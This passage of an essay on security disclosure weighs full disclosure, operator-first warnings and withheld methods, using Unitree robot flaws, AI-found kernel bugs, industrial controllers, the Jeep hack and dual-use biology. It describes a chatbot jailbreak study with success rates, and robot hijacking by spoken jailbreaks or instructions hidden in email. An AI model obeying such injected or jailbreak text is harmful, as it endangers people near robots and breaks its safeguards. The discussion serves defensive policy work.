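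Supporters of publication can point to Unitree's change of tone. In July the company spoke of years of work, but nine days after publication it said that most of the work was complete. Yet owners spent at least 17 days with a public exploit and no fix. A year later, Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) relayed a report by Tech Times that independent researchers had still not documented a public patch. However, Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, describes a later attack that needed a robot-specific key from Unitree's cloud, which suggests that the company no longer relied on one key for all its robots.

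Publication can also fail to produce any pressure. Heise's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* reports that a researcher drew attention to the Go1 backdoor on X in December 2023, and that Unitree took more than a year to withdraw the key that made it work. Attackers could read the post as easily as anyone else, but it did not attract the press coverage and political interest that the researchers received in 2025.

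Makris has since stopped reporting flaws to Unitree in private. In February 2026 the Austin Hackers Association (AHA!), a group that issues public vulnerability records, published a flaw he had found in how Unitree protects its firmware updates. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) explains that nobody had tried to notify the company, "given past hostility". A tool for altering the updates came out the same day. The immediate danger was smaller than in September, because AHA! knew of no public way to install an altered update on someone else's robot unnoticed. Hobbyists could also use the tool to modify their own robots.

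Permanently refusing to notify a vendor before publishing makes less sense if the vendor improves. Paganini reports that Unitree fixed its cloud service in 2026 within about two months of being told of the flaw, and paid the finder a $5,000 reward. Both private pressure and the publicity of 2025 may have contributed, since Unitree had already created its security address in May of that year and advertised for security staff around June.

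### Maintainers flooded with AI-found bugs

Supporters of full disclosure have long argued that attackers may already know about a flaw that its finder is keeping secret. Evidence was scarce because attackers rarely reveal what they know. In 2026, people who maintain open-source software began to see how often different people were finding the same flaw.

Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, a widely used system for running cloud services. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted on 28 April to oss-security, a public mailing list on open-source software security, Stanley (2026) asked whether there was still any point in an embargo. His projects were receiving a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models, and if one person could find a bug by asking a model, someone else probably could too. He also worried about leaks,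 since AI companies may train their models on what users type, including a maintainer's request for help with a secret fix.

Several maintainers replied that they were seeing such duplicates. Clemens Lang, of the software company Red Hat, said that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issue while it was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, wrote that duplicates were arriving within the few days it took to accept a fix (Greg KH, 2026). Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, had seen up to three reports of one issue in two days.

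Tarreau (2026) concluded that "Embargoes now play against security", because users remain exposed while maintainers hold back a fix. He didn't think restricting the strongest models would change this, since a determined attacker could run a small model several times. Coopersmith (2026) added that the developers of three programs that run the internet's address system seemed to agree.

In a second message, Stanley gave reasons more related to workload. OpenStack already limited embargoes to 90 days, but its coordinators were managing so many private reports that they were breaking embargoes by accident. Developers were turning to public AI services to keep up, even for reports that were supposed to be secret. If he made each report public on arrival, many more people could help with the fix.

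Others on the list disagreed. Dahlman (2026) pointed out that a bug a small model finds on a home computer is very different from one that Anthropic spends tens of thousands of dollars to find. He also argued that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws more than their repair. Going public does not close that gap, he said, because it turns every report into an emergency, and maintainers who keep switching between emergencies fix less.

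A bug reporter who signed as Jacob and wrote from a ROI AI company address (2026) had sent OpenStack about a dozen issues. He said that Stanley had not called any of them a duplicate, but OpenStack had still made a serious one public. He considered this negligent and said he would not have reported the issue if he had known it would be published. He also said that more openness made it easier for him to use language models to search public bug reports and code reviews for security details that engineers had let slip, and attackers can run the same searches.

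Stanley also passed on objections from colleagues. Some business contracts promise that the AI company will not learn from a customer's prompts. New data was taking about six months to reach public models, much longer than an OpenStack embargo lasts. And if a bug counts as public whenever someone could find it with enough time and money, then every bug is public. Stanley decided to keep urging colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

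The duplicate reports are good evidence that secrecy gives little protection for bugs that ordinary AI tools can find. They don't show that attackers have those bugs, because the people filing the reports were trying to help, and they are little evidence about flaws reported only once. When Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed treating anything found with more or less standard AI tools as public, Tarreau replied on 6 May that this was "only 99.9% true", because skill and luck could still lead one person to a bug that nobody else would find.

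The kernel developers later adopted a version of Torvalds's proposal. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, tells anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because such bugs are often found by several researchers on the same day. It also tells them not to post a reproducer (the code or instructions that trigger the bug), but to mention that they have one and let maintainers ask for it privately. So the kernel developers now publish promptly but not in full, even though they have more evidence of rediscovery than almost anyone.

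In his own work, Tarreau similarly releases fixes quickly and leaves unneeded details out of the accompanying notes. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that people who build products on the kernel can then miss security fixes. Greg KH answered that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would require projects to report their security fixes from the end of 2027, which was then about 18 months away.

Little of this applies directly to a robot like the G1. The case for publishing quickly is strongest where a fix can follow within days. Kernel developers can release a fix that soon after publishing a bug, and outsiders can write it for them. Only Unitree can issue official firmware for its robots, so publishing a flaw in that firmware brings in few extra people who can repair it.

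### Jailbreaks that anyone can use

In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) argue that hiding their jailbreak method "provides limited security benefit" because the attack needs no special access or equipment, while publishing it helps other researchers and AI companies build defences. The attack targets OpenAI's chatbots and fits into a single message. On 20 harmful requests, it succeeded in 24% of attempts against GPT-5.4, which refused all 20 when asked plainly.

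They still told OpenAI first, and gave it the full method, results and prompts. In the published paper they removed the harmful examples from the prompts and cut the chatbots' answers short, and they offer the complete answers only to researchers with a legitimate reason. An early warning made sense even by their own argument, because six of the ten OpenAI models they tested resisted every attempt, which suggests that the company already knew how to train a model to withstand the attack.

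The argument also overlooks that an attack can be hard to discover but easy to carry out once someone has explained it. Polyakov and Kuznetsov made 1,550 attempts just to find out which features of the prompt mattered, and one small change raised the success rate on their test requests from 52% to 100%. Anyone who reads the paper benefits from that work. But hiding a method protects little when people would stumble on it anyway, as with the reworded requests in the RoboPAIR study.

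### Owners who cannot patch

Full disclosure developed among people who ran their own computers and could often change the software themselves, which most robot owners can't do. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, whose company Alias Robotics specialises in robot security, told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real". After 20 September an attacker could download working code, but an ordinary owner had no patch to install. Publication may increase the danger to such owners without helping them fix the flaw.

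Supporters reply that owners can reduce the danger from a machine without repairing it. Mayoral-Vilches advised people with Unitree robots to connect them only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to disable Bluetooth. Owners can also switch the robot off. They can take any of these steps the day they hear of the flaw, without the vendor's cooperation. Under Arora and colleagues' model, earlier publication is better in such cases.

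How well this works depends on what the owner uses the robot for. Humanoid Guide cites Tech Times as reporting that 74% of Unitree's 2025 humanoid sales went to universities, research institutions and individual developers. Most of them could probably leave a robot switched off for a few weeks without much disruption. A police force that has sent a robot dog into a building in place of an officer would find that much harder. Some precautions can also stop a robot from working properly, as heise warned could happen if owners changed the Go1's well-known default password and broke scripts that relied on it.

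An owner who wants to isolate a robot needs to know which models are affected and what to turn off. That is a reason to warn owners promptly, but the warning doesn't need to include working code. Supporters of full publication can argue that owners can't always rely on a vendor's claim to have fixed a flaw. When Unitree announced that its fixes were nearly ready, anyone with a robot and the published exploit could test whether an update had worked. A few independent testers could provide much of this benefit without the code being released to everyone.

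Isolation also fails when owners never hear the warning. Makris and Finisterre published on GitHub, a site for programmers, and the specialist press reported the story within days. A university robotics laboratory would probably have seen it. A hotel or a school with one robot in the lobby might not have, and because the attack could spread over Bluetooth, a robot left switched on could infect others nearby. Passers-by had no control over whether a robot was switched on.

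## The case for warning operators first, as with industrial equipment, cars and medical devices

Operators of power stations, waterworks and factories have long used equipment they can't easily patch. The people who handle security flaws in such equipment therefore focus less on patches and more on what operators can do without them. They want operators to receive precautions as early as possible, if necessary before the public learns of the flaw. The attack method can be published later or kept private.

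Cars and medical devices raise a similar problem, because their owners can't repair the software either and a successful attack can kill someone.

### Equipment that has to keep running

An industrial control system is the set of computers that runs a physical process. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of this work. They are small, rugged computers that open valves, start pumps and switch power. Owners expect them to last for decades. SecurityWeek's *From Basecamp to Icefall* describes products designed long ago that plants still use and manufacturers still make, and says that replacing them all is probably unrealistic.

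A web browser restarts in seconds after an update, but a plant may have to halt production to update a controller and then test the process before starting again. Many operators therefore wait for the next planned shutdown. The update can also be hazardous, because a controller that behaves slightly differently afterwards might overfill a tank or stop a cooling pump. Precautions can have such effects too. ICS-CERT, the US government team that handled industrial flaws before CISA absorbed its work, advised operators in *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors* (2012) to isolate some vulnerable controllers, but reminded them to assess the impact first.

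Robots are newer, but some owners are already in the same position, because the G1's radio link has a flaw that Unitree says it can't fix with an update.

### What an industrial advisory contains

CISA published 508 industrial advisories in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026). An advisory normally identifies the vendor, the affected products and versions, the flaw's type and severity, and the industries that use the equipment. It also lists mitigations, which reduce the danger without removing the flaw. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency tries to give owners and operators information "focused on technical remediation and mitigation".

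In its advisory on St. Jude Medical's home monitor for heart implants, for example, CISA named the security firm that found the flaw and warned that a highly skilled attacker could exploit it remotely. It also said that the manufacturer had confirmed the flaw and produced new software, and that an outside firm had checked the fix. This gave hospitals information they could act on but left an attacker with most of the work of exploiting the flaw.

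CISA's timetable is looser than the usual deadline, with no standard publication date. The agency considers the possible harm to public safety, the mitigations available and the vendor's estimate of how long customers will need. Before publishing, it may arrange for users to have time to obtain, test and apply mitigations, which in practice means somebody has to contact them privately. If the vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish 45 days after first trying to contact it, with or without a patch. CERT/CC normally aims to publish after 45 days, although it will negotiate.

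This flexibility has led to long waits. Chemical Facility Security News (2016) reported that only 27% of ICS-CERT's cases from 2015 were resolved within 50 days, and 29% were still open after 200. Vendors usually meet Project Zero's 90-day deadline. The comparison is rough, though, because closing a case isn't the same as releasing a fix, and the two groups handle different products.

Until a patch arrives, operators have several ways to make an attack harder or less harmful:

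- Isolation. The operator takes the controller off the internet and puts a firewall between it and the office network, so that an attacker has to get past something else first.
- Disabling a function. If nobody needs to reprogram a controller remotely, the operator can turn that feature off. An attacker who reaches the controller then has one less way to change what it does.
- Manual control. Staff work the valve or pump by hand, which takes the vulnerable computer out of the process but requires enough trained people.

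These measures only help if operators carry them out properly. Dragos, which sells industrial security products and services, found poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81% of its assessments. The figure comes from its annual review and appears in Dragos' *Launched* (2026).

### When the advice is missing or late

Dragos also reported that 25% of the advisories it examined in 2025 offered neither a patch nor a mitigation. It supplied alternative mitigations for 52%. The company has a commercial interest in finding official advice inadequate, and its numbers are not entirely consistent. In a press release, Dragos put the share of flaws with an incorrect severity score at 25%, while its *OT Vulnerability Management* gives 15%. But even the lower figure would mean that operators are regularly misinformed about what to fix first.

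Operators who receive an advisory without a mitigation learn that they have a problem but not what to do about it, and attackers can read the same advisory. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* gives a median of 24 days between the disclosure of a flaw and the appearance of a public exploit in 2025, far shorter than the wait for many planned shutdowns. Dragos describes an attack group it calls Azurite that quickly adopts published proof-of-concept code before operators have patched. This strengthens the case for leaving working code out of a warning.

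Most flaws are much less urgent. Dragos judged that only 3% needed immediate action, 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or be handled with other precautions, and 27% weren't worth fixing. EmberOT, another security vendor, counted 2,203 flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025 and found confirmed attacks using just 29 of them. The real number may be higher, since fewer than half of Dragos's assessments found adequate monitoring of the industrial network. Still, an operator who treats all 508 advisories from one year as emergencies will waste a lot of effort and may cause some unnecessary shutdowns.

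Delay is a more serious problem. In several investigations, Dragos told vendors about flaws that attackers were already using, then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure while attacks continued elsewhere. Project Zero allows seven days in such cases. Other plants could have isolated their equipment without a patch if warned. Industrial practice is supposed to put operators first, but they can be among the last to know when a warning has to wait for the vendor.

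### Project Basecamp

In 2012 six researchers assembled by Digital Bond, an industrial security firm, tried to end the waiting by publishing attacks on industrial controllers without telling the vendors. They had tested seven devices from well-known manufacturers, one of which stopped working early on. Digital Bond's *PLC Security* lists what they found in the others, including backdoors, poorly stored passwords and ways to replace the controller's program.

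Reid Wightman, who led the project, presented the results on 19 January at Digital Bond's own conference. The affected controllers were in use in the chemical, energy, water, nuclear and manufacturing industries. The same day, the team released exploit code for a General Electric device through Metasploit, a toolkit that lets people run exploits without writing them. Rapid7's *New Metasploit Module to Exploit GE PLC SCADA Devices* (2012) announced plans for exploits against three more manufacturers' products. Wightman (2012) released further tools on 14 February.

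Dale Peterson, Digital Bond's founder, told SecurityWeek that such attacks had been known in theory but were "difficult to demonstrate to a Plant Manager". He wanted owners to see how easily they could lose control. Digital Bond also worked with Tenable on software for owners to find vulnerable devices on their networks.

The team hoped for a "Firesheep moment". Firesheep, a browser add-on released in 2010, let anyone on an open Wi-Fi network take over other people's web accounts. Large websites had known about the weakness for years, but many began encrypting all their traffic only after the tool made the weakness embarrassing.

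ICS-CERT had no patch to offer, but it warned that the published tools could help less skilled attackers, particularly if they used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find targets. It advised owners to run the same searches for their own equipment, take controllers off the internet and separate them from business networks.

Ten years later, researchers at the security company Forescout checked whether controllers had improved. They found 56 flaws in products from ten manufacturers, all of them weaknesses in the basic design rather than programming mistakes. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of security research, told SecurityWeek that "not much" had changed. About 70% of the devices had some kind of security certification.

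Basecamp may have had some effect despite Forescout's findings, because the industry might have been even slower without it. But the findings suggest why the comparison with Firesheep was too hopeful. A website's operator can encrypt its connections by changing its own servers, whereas a controller manufacturer has to redesign the product, and then its customers have to buy and install the new one. Unitree's cloud service is like the website in this respect, and the G1's radio link is like the controller.

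Peterson answered the charge that he was arming attackers by arguing in 2013 that most individual flaws mattered little, because most controllers were insecure by design. An intruder who reaches a controller that obeys any command doesn't need an exploit. Forescout's team supported part of this argument by learning to attack the simplest systems in one day to two weeks. Basecamp probably gave skilled attackers little they couldn't have worked out themselves, but it saved less skilled attackers that work, and owners couldn't install a fix in response.

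### The Jeep recall

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek gave the manufacturer much more notice. They found they could interfere with a Jeep Cherokee's engine, brakes and steering through its internet-connected entertainment system. The dates below come from their paper, *Remote Car Hacking* (2015), and from the chronology that FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, gave the US car safety regulator, NHTSA.

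| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside security test shows Fiat Chrysler that the system has an open communications port |
| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek report an exposed service in the system |
| March 2015 | They report that they can send commands to the car's internal network, and say they will present their work in August |
| May 2015 | They report that the exposed service can be reached over the mobile network |
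| 15 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler tells NHTSA staff about its planned update |
| 16 July 2015 | Fiat Chrysler releases the update |
| 21 July 2015 | *Wired* publishes an account of the attack; NHTSA asks for a recall |
| 23–24 July 2015 | The mobile carrier, Sprint, blocks the route into the cars; Fiat Chrysler recalls about 1.4 million vehicles |

Fiat Chrysler started building improvements into new cars in July 2014, but owners of older cars had to wait another year. The company's chronology shows no contact with NHTSA about the flaw until 18 months after the first test. A spokesman told Claims Journal (2015) that the company had only recently learned the "precise means" of the attack. It may not have known every step, but the researchers had told it in May that the flaw could be reached remotely.

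The first warning to owners was also poor. *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* (Levin, 2015) notes that Fiat Chrysler announced a security update without explaining that hackers could control the cars. Owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer. In The Truth About Cars' *Security Flaw in Uconnect Lets Hackers Remotely Kill Jeep's Engine* (2015), a reporter recounts asking what had prompted the update and being told "nothing in particular". That answer would have given owners little reason to install the update quickly.

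Valasek said there would have been no recall if "we didn't have the Wired article", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Jeep hackers* (2015). NHTSA asked for the recall on the day the article appeared, which fits his account. But by then Fiat Chrysler had already briefed the regulator and released an update, and the researchers' conference talk was only weeks away. The approaching talk may have prompted the update, while the article may have led to the recall.

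*Wired*'s reporter was driving on a public highway when Miller and Valasek stopped the Jeep from accelerating, with a lorry coming up behind. Critics called this reckless. The two replied that they had tested the steering and brakes in a car park, and that an earlier television demonstration in a closed area had changed nothing. This explains why they wanted a dramatic film, but the other drivers on the road had not agreed to take part.

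Sprint's block did the most to reduce the danger quickly. It closed the long-distance route into every affected car at once, without owners having to do anything. An attacker would then have to get close to an unpatched car. The block didn't depend on the recall or a car software update, so it could probably have come soon after May, when Fiat Chrysler learned that the exposed service was reachable over the mobile network.

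Miller and Valasek held back part of the attack. Before their August talk, they said they would leave out pieces of code needed to repeat it. Fiat Chrysler still objected to any release of "how-to information". By the time they spoke, the published method no longer worked at long range. "There's no way to use the attack … now", Valasek said at a press briefing quoted in Dark Reading's *Jeep Hack 0Day*. In May 2017 the pair released all their car research, including later work on a Cherokee with updated software, as Hackaday's *Car Security Experts Dump All Their Research and Vulnerabilities Online* (2017) reports.

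By then, nearly all the recalled cars had either received the remedy or been inspected by dealers and found not to need it, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

| Report date | Vehicles remedied | Share of recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

NHTSA's investigators reviewed 30 complaints from owners who believed or suspected that hacking was involved. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2016) records that 26 of them arrived after the *Wired* article and that none involved a confirmed attack. The publicity seems to have caused some false alarms but no known injuries.

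The Jeep case supports warning people about a danger well before publishing the attack method. Owners learned of the attack in July 2015, and the complete research came out almost two years later. The case also shows that several months of private notice can pass without the people in danger hearing anything useful.

### St. Jude's heart devices

In August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published claims that attackers could interfere with St. Jude Medical's pacemakers and defibrillators through patients' home monitors. An attack might make an implant pace the heart at a dangerous rate or drain its battery, according to Fortune (2017). The security company MedSec had done the research. Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists.

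The two firms did not warn St. Jude first. CenterWatch's *St. Jude cybersecurity vulnerabilities spark medical device hacking debate* quotes them as explaining that notice would simply have given the company a chance to prepare. Guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised that December encourages researchers to contact the manufacturer or the FDA. A researcher who distrusts a manufacturer can therefore still warn its regulator before telling investors.

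The financial motive was a good reason to check the claims, but the FDA confirmed that the home monitor was vulnerable. The agency issued a safety notice on 9 January 2017, and St. Jude released an update the same day, five months after the original report (The Washington Times, 2017). The FDA knew of no patient who had been harmed, according to The National Law Review's *Medical Device Manufacturers Face Cybersecurity Heartache*.

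Patients most needed to know whether to keep using the monitor. It could expose them to an attack, but it also let doctors check that the implant was working. The FDA decided that the health benefits outweighed the security risk. A frightened patient who unplugged the monitor in August might have been worse off, even though unplugging a vulnerable device is normally sensible.

Muddy Waters was poorly placed to give balanced advice because it stood to gain from alarm. It had predicted that devices could be recalled or sales halted, and by January 2017 neither had happened. But that August the FDA approved new firmware for the pacemakers themselves as part of a recall, and patients had to visit a clinic to receive it.

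### Powers that ordinary software regulators lack

If a flaw can injure people, the finder may be able to go to a safety regulator. NHTSA can order a recall of cars with a safety defect, and the FDA has similar powers over medical devices. A finder or coordinator can threaten to publish, but can't make a company contact 1.4 million owners and report every quarter on how many it has reached.

Fiat Chrysler agreed to a recall before NHTSA had to use its full powers. On 23 July the company's safety committee decided that the vulnerability was not a legal defect, but agreed to the recall anyway "in cooperation with NHTSA". The regulator later closed its investigation without ruling on whether the vulnerability was a defect. The case shows that a recall can work for a security flaw, but leaves open whether a manufacturer that refused one would lose.

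A jailbreak would be harder to establish as a defect if the robot maker disputed it. The model might obey a dangerous request on some attempts and refuse it on others, and the maker might argue that the fault lies in another company's product. It's also less obvious which regulator should act, because a humanoid might be a consumer product in a home, workplace equipment in a factory, and a research instrument in a university.

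### Robots with no owner on file

Car companies can trace most owners through vehicle registrations. By the first quarterly report on the Jeep recall, only 21,247 notices, or 1.5%, had failed to reach anyone. Robots have no comparable registration system. A vendor may know only the distributor or the first buyer, and a university may pass a robot to another department without telling the vendor.

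If a robot needs an online account, its vendor can also send warnings through the app. But these warnings miss owners who never registered and careful owners who have already taken their robots offline. Vendors could ask buyers for a separate safety contact and let later owners update it. They would then have to protect a list of vulnerable machines and where to find them.

A warning may also reach someone who doesn't know what to do with it. Many industrial companies employ engineers who understand their equipment, yet Dragos found poor network separation at most of the sites it assessed. A school with one robot may have nobody who can interpret a list of software versions. Even a larger operator can miss a warning, as Nottinghamshire Police apparently did with its robot dog.

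An advisory for such owners would have to start with physical steps that a caretaker could take. The right step depends on how the attack reaches the system, and each has a drawback.

| Way in | What an operator could do at once | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Disconnect the robot from the internet | Remote monitoring, and possibly the update that fixes the flaw |
| Short-range radio | Keep the robot away from places open to strangers, or switch it off | Most uses in a lobby, shop or street |
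| Instructions hidden in email | Disconnect the robot's AI system from email | Some automatic scheduling or task handling |
| Spoken jailbreak | Turn off voice commands, or limit who can give them | Much of the reason for putting a language model in the robot |

None of these steps requires a retrained model, so an operator can reduce the danger even when the model's developer has no reliable fix. This is a strong argument for applying industrial practice to AI flaws. The operator also doesn't need the text of the jailbreak. A warning that "strangers can make this robot ignore its safety rules by speaking to it" would be enough to justify turning off voice control.

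Warning operators first works less well when the operator is the attacker, which is rare in a factory but can easily happen with a jailbreak. Telling every operator that a safeguard is easy to bypass could encourage the few who want to misuse the machine, and they could ignore any advice to restrict it. Only a change by the robot maker or the model's developer would help against them.

Robot makers should therefore look for an equivalent of Sprint's block. If a robot relies on a model that runs on a developer's servers, the developer might be able to suspend a dangerous feature on every affected robot. The robot's vendor could do the same through its cloud service. This would protect people even when a robot's owner isn't paying attention, but it would have to leave the robot in a safe state. Cutting off a humanoid's controller while the robot is carrying something heavy could cause the injury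 that the warning was meant to prevent. Robots that run entirely on their own hardware may have no central connection through which to suspend a feature.

Warnings can also get lost between companies, a problem Project Zero's early notices are meant to ease. Forescout found flaws in controllers that the supplier of a shared software component had already disclosed. Other manufacturers using the component had never passed the warning on. To warn the right owners, each robot maker would need a record of which robots contain which outside components.

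Buyers can ask about some of this before they choose a robot. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests that water companies use the 2026 guidance for vendors to judge their suppliers. A hotel or school could ask a robot maker how it warns customers, how long it will provide updates, and which functions still work offline. It should also ask whether the emergency stop works without the robot's main software, because otherwise an attacker who controls that software might be able to disable the stop.

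## The case for withholding methods, as in dual-use biology

An operator can turn off a robot's voice control without seeing the sentence that hijacks it. Some biologists reason similarly about experiments that could help someone start an epidemic or make a toxin. They announce the result but restrict the details needed to repeat the work.

Biologists call such work dual-use research because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or for weapons. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) gives the example of software that estimates how deadly a new virus is or how readily it spreads. Vaccine designers can use those estimates, but so could someone who wants to make a virus deadlier or more contagious.

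The case for withholding a method is strongest when a reader could do serious harm by following it and no patch would make it harmless. Coordinated disclosure then loses much of its point, because the delay is supposed to give users time to become safe. If nobody can produce a fix, the method is just as dangerous after 90 days. Supporters of withholding therefore want to limit who can read the method indefinitely, but they still want the public to know that the danger exists, how serious it is and which precautions help.

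### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave this kind of danger its usual name. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread, when the information may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Several of the types Bostrom described matter for disclosure:

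- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The robot equivalent is an exact prompt or working exploit code.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a skilled person needs. Simply showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at a danger that is already public. An attacker has countless options, and learning which one worries the experts shortens the search.

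Redaction works best against data hazards, which are specific details that someone could use to cause harm. If a paper reports that one spoken sentence can take over a certain humanoid robot but leaves out the sentence, it still reveals the idea. The idea may be enough for a skilled attacker, but not for someone who wants a sentence to copy.

Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices one may conclude that the secret is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Announcing in a paper that a dangerous prompt has been removed could attract similar interest.

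Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it. Bostrom catalogued the ways knowledge can do harm but left open how those harms compare with the benefits. A routine security advisory meets his definition because attackers read advisories, yet publishing one is usually right.

### The H5N1 flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed roughly half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 two teams made versions of it that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. Both argued that health officials needed to know which changes to look for in wild viruses.

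The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | Fouchier describes his result at a flu conference in Malta |
| 20 December 2011 | The US government announces the board's advice: publish the conclusions, but omit the details needed to repeat the work |
| January 2012 | Flu researchers agree to pause such experiments for 60 days; the pause lasts about a year |
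| February 2012 | A World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favours full publication after a delay |
| 30 March 2012 | The board reverses its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's |
| May and June 2012 | *Nature* and then *Science* publish the papers in full |

The board changed its mind partly because it had learned more. Fouchier had clarified, for example, that ferrets which caught his virus through the air did not die from it. The board also heard more about how the findings could help officials who monitor wild viruses.

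Redaction had also proved difficult. Many scientists and health officials had a good reason to see the missing details, and there was no system for giving the details only to them. Participants at the Geneva meeting concluded that no one could build such a system quickly, since governments would have to agree on who held the information and who qualified to receive it. National law was a further complication, because the Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper to an American journal.

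The board had first recommended a form of managed access that did not exist. Without it, the realistic choice was between publishing everything and keeping the details from people who could have used them to protect the public. Nobody has publicly reported a harmful use of either paper, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because few people could have carried out the experiments and fewer still would have wanted to.

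### A botulinum toxin with a secret sequence

Botulinum toxin causes botulism, a paralysing illness that doctors treat with antitoxin. In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of the California Department of Public Health, reported that bacteria from a baby with botulism made what looked like a new type of the toxin, which they called type H. Their tests suggested that the available antitoxins would not work well against it. After consulting federal agencies, they published the finding in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* but left out the toxin's genetic sequence, which they planned to release only once a treatment existed.

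This case fitted the two conditions almost perfectly. The sequence could have helped someone produce the toxin, and there seemed to be no medical countermeasure, the equivalent of a patch.

Later testing undermined the second condition. In 2015 scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid of the known types A and F, and that existing type A antitoxin neutralised it. The bacterium's genome was public by early 2015.

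For more than a year, other laboratories could not use the sequence to check whether the toxin was really new or to design a genetic test for it, which hospitals might have needed if more cases had appeared. The sequence was kept secret because of the claim that no treatment worked, but secrecy made that claim harder to test. Barash and Arnon's caution was understandable in 2013, because releasing the sequence of a toxin that really was untreatable could have led to deaths. But they would probably have learned sooner that the danger was smaller if more laboratories had received the sequence and the bacteria early on, under whatever terms the government thought necessary.

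A vendor or finder who calls a jailbreak unfixable makes a similar claim. If only they have the prompt, nobody else can look for a fix.

### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Laboratories usually order the genes they need from companies that make DNA to specification. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with sequences from known toxins and pathogens. On a Microsoft podcast, James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience said that AI design tools weaken this check because they can produce a protein whose sequence looks unlike any the software checks for.

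In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used freely available AI tools to change the sequence of ricin, a plant toxin, while keeping its predicted shape much the same. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, checked thousands of the variants, and their screening software missed nearly all of them.

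Horvitz's team took an early paper on the finding to the workshop. Greg McKelvey, then the US National Security Council's biosecurity lead, told them they probably didn't want to distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The team then spent ten months working in confidence with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and the makers of screening software. Jake Beal, whose company RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, had to help decide whom to include. The team saw no point in excluding anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours.

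The full study used about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The researchers worked only on computers and never made the proteins. Before the updates, one screening program flagged only about 23% of the variants. After the updates, screening caught an average of 72%, including nearly all of the most hazardous designs, according to Ticong (2025) in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that about 3% of the potentially dangerous sequences still got through. Many of the variants that the software missed had probably changed too much to work as toxins, so the 72% average matters less than it seems to.

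The team waited until suppliers had widely adopted the updates before it tried to publish. *Science* rejected the first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz told The Tech that he wasn't surprised, because the whole aim was to keep bad actors from reproducing it. Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts advised the team on what to release. Some wanted complete openness so that others could check and extend the work, and some wanted restraint.

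The paper appeared on 2 October 2025 with the kind of managed access that the H5N1 board had lacked. The sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the terms:

- A researcher tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and an expert committee reviews the request.
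- IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries up to working software, so that a successful applicant needn't receive everything.
- The researcher signs a usage agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.
- IBBIS can lift the restrictions when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation will take over the archive if IBBIS closes.

Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the archive permanently. Horvitz believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse such a system. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), Horvitz says the design tools' rewriting was meant to "preserve their structure, and potentially their function". Whether the function survived was still unknown at publication.

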